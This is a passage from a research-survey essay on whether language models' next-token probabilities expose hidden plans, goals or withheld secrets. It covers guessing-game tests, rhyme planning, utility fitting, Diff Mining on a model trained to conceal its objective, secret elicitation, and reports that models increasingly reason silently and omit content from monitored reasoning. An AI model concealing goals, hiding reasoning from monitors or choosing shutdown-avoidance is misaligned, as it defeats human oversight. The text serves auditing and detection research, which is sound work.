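Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the last row gives a background rate of 62 percent, the share of questions that a model that never saw the facts still answered correctly within 128 tries, presumably because many answers are easy to guess. At 128 tries, a correct answer is only 1.4 times as likely (0.886 / 0.622) from a model that learned the facts as from one that never did. With a single try the ratio is 1.7, so taking more samples finds more facts, but each correct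 answer is weaker evidence that the model learned the fact.

The two strongest methods scored below the model that never saw the facts. RULE's score of 0.041 means that the model avoids answers that a model that never saw the facts would often guess. An unusually low probability can therefore also be a sign of training, in this case to suppress an answer.

A recovered fact is stronger evidence of remaining knowledge when it is harder to guess. In a test on news articles, one question asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Several unlearned models produced the right answer, 669, within 64 tries, but so did the model that had never trained on the article. Another question asked for the full name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv. In the example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the NPO model correctly answered "Moshe Ben-David", while the model trained without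 data about him answered "Amos Golan". The name is much better evidence of remaining knowledge than the bus number.

The tokens after the unlikely one can help distinguish recall from guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once sampling picked the first token of a forgotten answer, the model often gave the following tokens high probability. If "Moshe" has a probability of 0.01 but "Ben-David" then has 0.95, the model probably retains the link between them. A model that was guessing would be more likely to spread its probability over many surnames. The low probability of "Moshe" shows that the model rarely starts the answer, but it doesn't show how well the model remembers the rest.

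Failing to sample a fact doesn't prove that the model has lost it, either. Gekhman and colleagues' probes sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples.

### Rare outputs at scale

For someone who runs a model, a small probability can matter whatever the model believes. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, about ten in every ten million will be harmful, whether the cause is a hidden goal, a villain in the training text or an error in the output matrix. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, only partly helps. Six successive tokens with a probability of 0.1 each also have a combined probability of one in a million, and top-p sampling may keep all six.

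Developers can't test a model on as many requests as the public will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore tried to predict the worst cases from small tests. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows some behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one such response to n queries is

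1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is 63 percent, although no single query is dangerous on its own.

Their forecasts rely on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They assume that −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, and they estimate the factor from the ten highest values in the test. In this invented example, the first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts:

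| One query in | −ln Q | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 |

A test of 1,000 queries would suggest that the model almost always refuses, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that works more than a third of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, including tests with only 100 queries, the typical error was a factor of about 50. They mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text, because it can be computed in a single pass through the model.

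Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, such as one that made it a health assistant, and asked two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would give the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the test had pushed that option above 0.5, the error was 0.14. They caution that such answers may not match what the model does in open-ended tasks. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, and an attacker who adapts would violate that assumption.

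*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a single query using fewer samples than direct sampling needs. If that chance is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful replies about 95 percent of the time. The method instead samples from an altered, unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. If 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the estimate is (100 / 500) / 2,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates how likely rare outputs are but does not identify what causes them.

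### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates the probability of a different kind of rare event. The models it studies always output the most likely token, so each input has exactly one output. The paper estimates the share of random inputs that produce a chosen token. An estimate of one in a million means that one input in a million produces the token every time.

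A model that behaves well until it sees some rare cue might give a harmful action almost no probability on every test input, but a probability near 1 on an input that contains the cue. The tails of its distributions on the test inputs would then give no evidence of the harmful behavior. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests instead testing on random inputs from a range wide enough to include the cue, even with a tiny probability, and estimating how often the model would take the harmful action.

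The experiments tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use only the compute of about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the target token more likely, worked best.

A second approach needs no example of the rare event, so it can still work when finding a triggering input is practically impossible. It records the final hidden states for many ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million artificial hidden states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. This estimate depends on the two parts being independent. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary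 sampling.

These methods are far from a test for hidden plans. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the outputs were single tokens, while a harmful plan would probably unfold over many steps. The Alignment Research Center's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors sometimes below 30 percent for events 100 times too rare for ordinary sampling to find with the same amount of computation, but those results are for simple networks with random weights.

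## Whether a model holds an intention that a next-token distribution could reveal

A next-token distribution could reveal a model's plan to leave a security hole in a program only if the model keeps that plan from one line of code to the next. Guessing games are a simple test of whether models keep anything in this way, because a model hosting the game has to choose a secret and stick to it without stating it.

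### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They inserted a fixed reply in which the model claims to have thought of a number, and then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" They asked about 2, 3 and so on in separate copies of the conversation, with 200 trials for each number.

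If an honest player picks a number x before hearing the question, the chance of a "yes" to number i is the chance that x is i. Added over all ten numbers,

Σ_i P(yes to i) = Σ_i P(x = i) = 1

This holds even if the player likes some numbers more than others. For most of the 17 models, the sum was far lower. It was 0 for seven of them and below 0.05 for four more.

| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
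|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |

The August version of GPT-4o seems to pass, since sampling error alone could explain the extra 0.085. But Huang and colleagues also tried it with other ranges:

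| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2.18 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.08 | 0 |

A player who had settled on a number would score 1 every time. This model scored 1.6 with five numbers and 0.08 with twenty, so its result with ten looks like a coincidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that models answer by estimating how likely a guess is to be right. That would explain why "yes" becomes rare in long ranges, but not why the model scored 0 with two numbers, where a guess is right half the time.

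Even a sum of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number. A model that had chosen nothing and answered "yes" to each of the ten numbers with probability 0.1 would also get 1. If we asked it about each number in a separate copy of the conversation, it would say "yes" exactly once only 39 percent of the time, while a model that had committed to a number would do so every time. The August GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent, with small shares for other numbers, which gives it about a 49 percent chance of saying "yes" exactly once.

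### What fixed text implies

A person who plays this game 200 times may think of a different number each round, but a model can't here, because its hidden states at each position depend only on its weights and the text up to that point, and the text before the question was the same in every trial. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) makes the same point about the cache, the stored results that let a model avoid reprocessing earlier text. Randomness enters only when the system samples a token. If the model silently chose a number before the question, it would therefore choose the same one in all 200 trials, and an honest model would answer "yes" to that number every time and "no" to all the others.

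This prediction is stricter than requiring a sum of 1, and the August GPT-4o fails it. Its 60.5 percent for 7 can't mean that it had chosen 7 in about 60 percent of the trials and something else in the rest.

In practice, the states may vary slightly. When Huang and colleagues set top-p to 0.1, the system should have given the more likely answer every time, yet the model said "yes" to 7 in 82 percent of trials. The logits must have differed between runs, probably because commercial services don't do the arithmetic exactly the same way each time. A silent choice could in principle depend on that variation, but if the system reprocessed the conversation at the next turn, it might not make the same choice again.

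The experiment therefore rules out that most of these models chose a number in advance and reliably reported it, but they may have represented a number without reporting it. A model with a strong bias towards "no" would score 0 whatever its hidden states contained, much as the small logic model described earlier answered YES to everything while its logits still ranked the conclusions. Huang and colleagues counted answers without examining logits or hidden states, so we don't know whether a default such as 7 was already present before the question. The researchers also inserted the claim to have chosen a number, rather than having the models write it.

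A decision that a model doesn't write down can still leave a trace in the cache, so Kocakir and Ugurdag go too far when they add that it leaves none in the hardware. Someone could in principle compute everything in the cache from the text and the weights, but the cache can store the result of a computation the model has already done. For example, a model could work out a number from the user's opening message, and later positions could read it from the cache.

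### Longer games

In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model claimed to have an object in mind and answered up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5 percent of games.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the lack of a lasting internal choice, but their control experiments weaken this inference. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it finished only 21 percent of games without a contradiction. When they also gave it the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and so on, it finished 27.5 percent. Most games still failed even though the model had nothing to remember, so contradictions in this game are weak evidence that the model holds no secret object.

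Kocakir and Ugurdag used a game with clearer answers. In Bulls and Cows, the host thinks of a number with five different digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. On 26 November 2026 they played five games against ChatGPT Voice, using a program to choose guesses consistent with every earlier answer. In every game, the assistant claimed to have picked a number but contradicted itself, first at turns 4 to 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the program guessed 73685, the assistant replied that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that was inconsistent with most of its answers. In the other, it said it had forgotten the number.

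A host that had a real secret but scored guesses poorly would also contradict itself, but it would have to misscore most of the guesses to produce this record. Five games on one account show that the problem persisted in a current product, but not how often it happens.

Consistent answers would not have proved that the model had settled on a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no secret and answers each guess as if its number were picked at random from those that fit its earlier answers. It never contradicts itself, and its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. This host is similar to the model in the role-play account of the guessing game, which never settles on an object.

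*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a host who sees only the public conversation cannot keep a fixed secret. If two words still fit the conversation, the host's reply has the same distribution whichever word is the secret. When the rules require different replies for the two words, the host can't be right about both. The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret given the same text, so it excludes only a freely chosen secret. A host that always used "apple", or that derived a word from the user's first message, could stay consistent without revealing the word.

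Baldelli and colleagues also split conversations into branches, asking for the secret in one branch and about other candidates in the rest. Ordinary chat models gave inconsistent answers at every size tested. Models became consistent when their private reasoning was kept from one turn to the next, because they could write the secret there. Many systems discard this reasoning after each turn, but according to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep it by default. An intention could then last for a whole conversation as text that the user doesn't see.

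### Planning a rhyme

These games require a model to hold an arbitrary choice, which ordinary text prediction gives it little training to do. Rhyming verse is different because a writer who knows the last word in advance can prepare for it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a poem's opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

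The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

To test whether the model used these features, Lindsey and colleagues changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line on "habit" and to change the words leading up to it. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", the model became likely to end on "green", but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. For instance, after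 "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They strengthened features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like", and "like a starving" leads up to the name of an animal. The "rabbit" features were therefore active before the model wrote the line and remained available while it wrote, and the line changed when the researchers edited them. This meets the working definition of an intention, though the aim is only to end a line with a certain word.

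Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan. They say that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present.

### Whether other models plan

Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, and they disagree about how common it is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for lines that rhyme with one sound and lines that rhyme with another, then added it at a single position at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Earlier words in the second line also changed.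 After a line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

But in most of these models, the edit worked well only on the last word of the first line, so it may have changed the word to be rhymed with and not any plan for the next line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore compared that word with the line break after it in 14 models. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in 63 percent of completions when the state was replaced at the best layer. In every other model,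 including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero. Those models seem to look back at the rhyming word when they need it and not to use the information at the line break, even where a probe could read it.

The changes Maar and colleagues saw in the middle of the line still need explaining. When they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, models filled the gap with the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line's earlier words had set up the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter comparison on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme worked about 40 percent of the time. But the line they wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did, so these models could aim at a rhyme without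 doing much to prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at that point and raised the probability of "an". Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them where a model had failed improved its choice. The smallest models always chose "a". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that, in late layers, the word after the article can already be predicted well from the hidden state that the model uses to choose the article.

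The evidence doesn't extend to long plans. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did. A future word that can be read from the hidden state may also be an option the model doesn't take, as "habit" was in the carrot poem. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a decoder may even learn to reconstruct such options from the hidden state's information about the situation. Larger models generally showed stronger planning in these experiments, but none of the experiments covered the best models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

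### Where a plan shows in the probabilities

At the line break in the carrot poem, "rabbit" is a very unlikely next token, because lines of verse rarely begin with it. Someone who read only that distribution would find "His" or "And" near the top and the planned word somewhere in the tail. The plan appears in the distribution over whole lines. The probability that the line ends in "rabbit" is

P(ends in "rabbit") = Σ_w P(w) × P(ends in "rabbit" | w)

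where w is the first word of the line. With invented numbers:

| First word | Probability | Share of such lines that end in "rabbit" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| His | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| And | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.60. If researchers suppressed the plan, the shares in the third column might fall to nearly zero while the probabilities in the second column stayed the same. The next-token distribution at the line break would then be identical with and without the plan.

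Individual distributions start to give some evidence of the planned word as the model gets closer to it. A high probability of "an" after the sentence about financial records is evidence that the next word begins with a vowel sound. This favours "accountant" over "bookkeeper" but doesn't distinguish "accountant" from "auditor". The raised probability of "like" in the poem is even weaker evidence, because many endings could follow it.

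Anyone who can sample from a model can estimate its distribution over endings without access to its hidden states. To estimate how likely the security hole is, they could have the model finish the program many times from the same point and count the versions with the hole. If 60 percent have it, the model and the text so far make the hole likely, but this doesn't show that the model planned it. The chain rule gives every model a distribution over endings, whether or not it plans. A model that improvised each line of code and usually made the same mistake could also produce the hole 60 percent of the time.

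A figure of 60 percent also wouldn't mean that the model had settled on the hole in 60 percent of the runs, because all the runs start from the same text and therefore from the same hidden states. Claude's state at the line break included both "rabbit" and "habit", and the tokens sampled afterwards helped determine which word it reached. To tell a plan from a habit, researchers have to change the state they suspect of holding the plan and see whether the later text changes with it, as the rhyme experiments did.

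### Reasoning without visible text

A plan to deceive someone would take more working out than a rhyme. Models used to need written steps for hard problems, which was one reason to doubt that they could form such plans silently, but that reason is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives figures from the report in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

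The trend seems linked to better next-token prediction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models get better at reasoning without written steps as their perplexity falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a lower value means better prediction. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved this reasoning. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence for the same link and argues that all leading companies should publish their own figures.

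Solving a problem silently is different from holding an aim. The user sets the problem and the model answers at once, so the model doesn't have to maintain an aim across many steps or keep one out of its output. The results show that a model can carry out long computations in its hidden states, but not that those states contain plans of the model's own.

They do change how much an observer can learn from a model's written reasoning. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. If every model with a harmful plan had to write it down, reasoning with no sign of a plan would rule one out. If half of such models could keep the plan out of the text, the same reasoning would only halve the odds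 that a plan exists (a likelihood ratio of 0.5).

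## Whether output probabilities can expose a trained goal or a withheld secret

If a model can keep an aim out of its written reasoning, an observer needs other ways to find it. For example, the observer can make the model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then infer which ranking would explain its choices.

### Preferences inferred from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They therefore calculated choice probabilities from the frequencies of sampled answers rather than from the logits.

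To turn these frequencies into a ranking, they treated the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the probability is 0.84. A fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match all the observed choices, and the means serve as the model's utilities.

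The choices were surprisingly coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form cycles in one set out of four. The fitted utilities predicted new choices better in larger models, and linear probes could recover these utilities from the hidden states. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems, some of them alarming. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

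One objection is that models often choose by position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever order they came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to pick a letter expresses indifference this way. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into 50–50, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted new choices much better.

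The improvement supports averaging, but it doesn't show that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent. Suppose a model's preference for x adds 1 to x's logit margin, and its bias towards "A" adds 5 when x is option A and subtracts 5 when x is option B. It chooses x with a probability of 0.998 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. The average is 0.508, which looks like indifference. Averaging the two logit margins, 6 and −4, gives 1, or a probability of 0.73. If position bias simply adds to the margin, as assumed here, the logits contain a preference that is barely detectable in the sampled answers.

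Wording is another concern. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software-engineering prompts. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated throughout. But an exchange rate between lives can change a lot while the correlation stays high. They modelled the utility of saving N lives in a country as a ln N + b, so if two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is

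exp((difference in b) / a)

With a = 0.5 and a difference of 1.15, the rate is about 10 to 1. If new wording reduces the difference to 0.80, the rate falls to about 5 to 1. Utilities in the study ranged from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.35 would hardly affect the correlation.

Critics also question what the prompt means. It presents the options as observations about the world, so a model may compare them as pieces of news. News that doctors saved a Norwegian from cholera implies there is cholera in Norway, so a model could assign that news a low utility without placing a low value on Norwegian lives.

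Even when cycles are rare, a model's choices may not fit a single noisy ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, but A over C only 60 percent of the time. There is no cycle, but under a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item, A should beat C at least 90 percent of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this requirement on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Nearly all the sets of choices violated the requirement more often than noise would explain, and significant violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

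A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, which resembles the earlier idea of an average over possible authors. But the extra rankings don't necessarily represent rival values, because one model's choices about city populations, which have right answers, took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to predict. Breaking the rule also doesn't rule out the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which allows noise to differ between outcomes. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the formula allows A to beat C only slightly more than 60 percent of the time. It can't produce the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 90 percent of the time each. It also can't produce a true cycle in the probabilities, which Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B.

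Even a perfectly coherent ranking might describe only how a model answers such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect other behaviour. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

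Judges who couldn't see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were also told to try hard, their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so they were able to do better. One possible explanation is that they didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real. Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that preferences predicted models' advice about donations and what they refused to do. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), another group found that the preferences models reveal through their choices are only moderately coherent.

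A model's forced choices are therefore good evidence of how it will answer similar questions. To count as an intention under the working definition, a preference must also influence the model's other outputs, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Comparing the logits before and after training

Forced choices work only if the investigator already suspects what the model might care about. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require such a guess. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, meaning the version before fine-tuning, even if that version was already an assistant.

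The investigator gives both models the same ordinary web text. At each position, after the text x, the investigator subtracts the base model's logit for every token v from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ_v(x) = logit_fine-tuned(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

The next step is to list the K tokens with the largest increases at that position. The score of a token is the number of positions at which it makes this list:

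s(v) = Σ_x [1 if v is among the K largest increases after x, otherwise 0]

Finally, the investigator reads the highest-scoring tokens and looks for a theme. The suggested settings are K = 100 and the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 text samples.

Suppose that after the text "The weather today is", the base model has a logit of 9 for "sunny" and −2 for "chocolate", and the fine-tuned model has 9.2 and 1. The odds of "chocolate" against "sunny" have risen from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 3,600. An observer who sampled a few hundred replies would probably miss this change, but subtracting the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's makes it easy to see, because the difference is 3 for "chocolate" and only 0.2 for "sunny". The subtraction also removes whatever probability the base model already gave the word, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the tail of a single distribution.

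Log-probabilities give the same list as logits, because at any one position a model's log-probabilities all differ from its logits by the same constant. But the investigator needs them for the whole vocabulary, so the 20 tokens that some commercial interfaces return are not enough.

Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model from an auditing game that Anthropic researchers designed in 2025. The Anthropic researchers taught a model 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Teams of investigators tried to discover the model's objective, and some failed after tens of hours of work. On an open copy of the model, built from Llama 3.3 70B, one pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

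| Token | Share of positions | Related belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | the shared theme, since all 52 concern AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | they favour recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | they favour answers that give an element's atomic number |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | they favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
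| "for" | 7.7% | none |
| "copper" | 7.2% | the belief about atomic numbers |

If the list were filled at random, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in it at 0.1 percent of positions. "For" appears far more often than that and slightly more often than "copper", so the real background rate is higher. A token's frequency therefore doesn't show whether it matters, and the investigator has to recognise that copper, aluminium and calcium belong together. Some common words, such as "math" and "Tech", may match by coincidence because the 52 beliefs cover such varied subjects, but "Kotlin", "Scala" and "Perl" are much harder to explain that way.

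Which words become more likely also depends on the text. Multilingual text raised the probability of colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems raised the probability of "odds", which corresponds to a belief about how to write probabilities.

In another test, a model had learned to give hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it. The tokens raised most often included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", each at more than 40 percent of positions. These words narrow the subject, though someone who didn't know the answer might guess "camera". Many other tokens on the list began with a dash, such as "—you", perhaps because the training hints contained many dashes. The method also found "cats" and "kitten" in a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on numbers, as in subliminal learning.

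### Traces of training and evidence of a goal

These results show that fine-tuning leaves traces in the logits, even on unrelated text and even after the model is trained to hide what it learned. A goal is only one possible cause of these traces. The probability of "chocolate" might rise because a model believes that reward models like chocolate, because it learned to add chocolate to recipes, or because it was trained on many articles about a cocoa shortage. The rise is strong evidence that the training involved chocolate, but it does little to distinguish between these explanations.

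Some of the tokens whose probabilities rose were unrelated to what the researchers wanted to teach. When the researchers mixed more web text into the training data, tokens related to pornography often became more likely. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that earlier training had suppressed it and the new training brought it back. An investigator who read these tokens as a sign of a hidden aim would be wrong. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the tokens that became more likely were "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which reflect a style of writing.

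Naming a hidden behaviour is also harder than finding a word connected with it. An investigator who finds "Kotlin" still doesn't know whether the model prefers or avoids nullable types. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, counts an investigation as successful only if one of its predictions describes the behaviour itself. Kocher and colleagues did test whether their lists help an AI investigator identify what a model had learned. For models trained on false facts about baking cakes, the investigator's reports scored higher with the list than without.

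The comparison also requires a suitable reference model. If the goal formed before the reference version was saved, both models have it and the subtraction removes it. If the reference has had no post-training, the difference includes everything that post-training changed, including politeness and refusals. Outsiders usually have no access to earlier versions of a company's model.

These test models may also be too easy to diagnose. Minder and colleagues, who proposed an earlier method based on hidden states, argue that fine-tuning on a single narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces. In response, Kocher and colleagues diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text, and Diff Mining still found more relevant tokens than the earlier method at every level of dilution. But commercial post-training covers thousands of subjects, and a goal learned from rewards may not involve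 distinctive words. For instance, a model that had learned to seek approval might raise the probability of only common words.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

An investigator who suspects a secret can also change the prompt. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use certain information but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, and another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt. The third had learned during training that its user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) and tailored its advice accordingly. A small language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

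They compared output-based methods with internal ones. The output-based methods involved only choosing the input text and sampling the model's continuation. In the most successful of these, the model completed text that the auditor had begun in either the assistant's or the user's role. The internal methods translated hidden states from a middle layer into tokens or short descriptions for the auditor to read. The table gives the auditor's success, in percent, when the model was asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instruction, the score is how closely the best of five guesses matched it.

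| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the model's reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus the best internal method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus the best output-based method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

One output-based method, having the model continue in the user's role, gave the best result in all three comparisons, while the best internal method was different for each secret. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which internal method to trust.

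The internal methods did much better on the secret word when the model answered ordinary requests instead of direct questions. The best of them raised the auditor's success from 42.1 to 85.1 percent. For the other two secrets, the best internal scores were slightly lower than on direct questions. The same readings from the original models, before the secret training, did not help with the secret word or the user's gender and often misled the auditor, so the signal came from that training.

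Cywiński and colleagues explain the low scores on direct questions by noting that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, especially when the secret is a word. Its hidden states during the refusal may therefore contain little trace of the secret. An investigator who looks for withheld information in a model's internal states has to read them while the model is using that information.

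What an observer can learn also depends heavily on which next-token distribution they read. After the question "What's my gender?", the likely tokens begin a refusal, but after a different prompt the same model gives high probability to the right answer. The training seems to have suppressed the information mainly in the assistant's replies to direct questions. For the secret word, it suppressed the English token much more widely, and the methods worked better when the auditor found a way around that token.

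The ranking of methods may change. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The trained model beat every earlier internal method on these three secrets and matched or exceeded the best output-based method on two of them.

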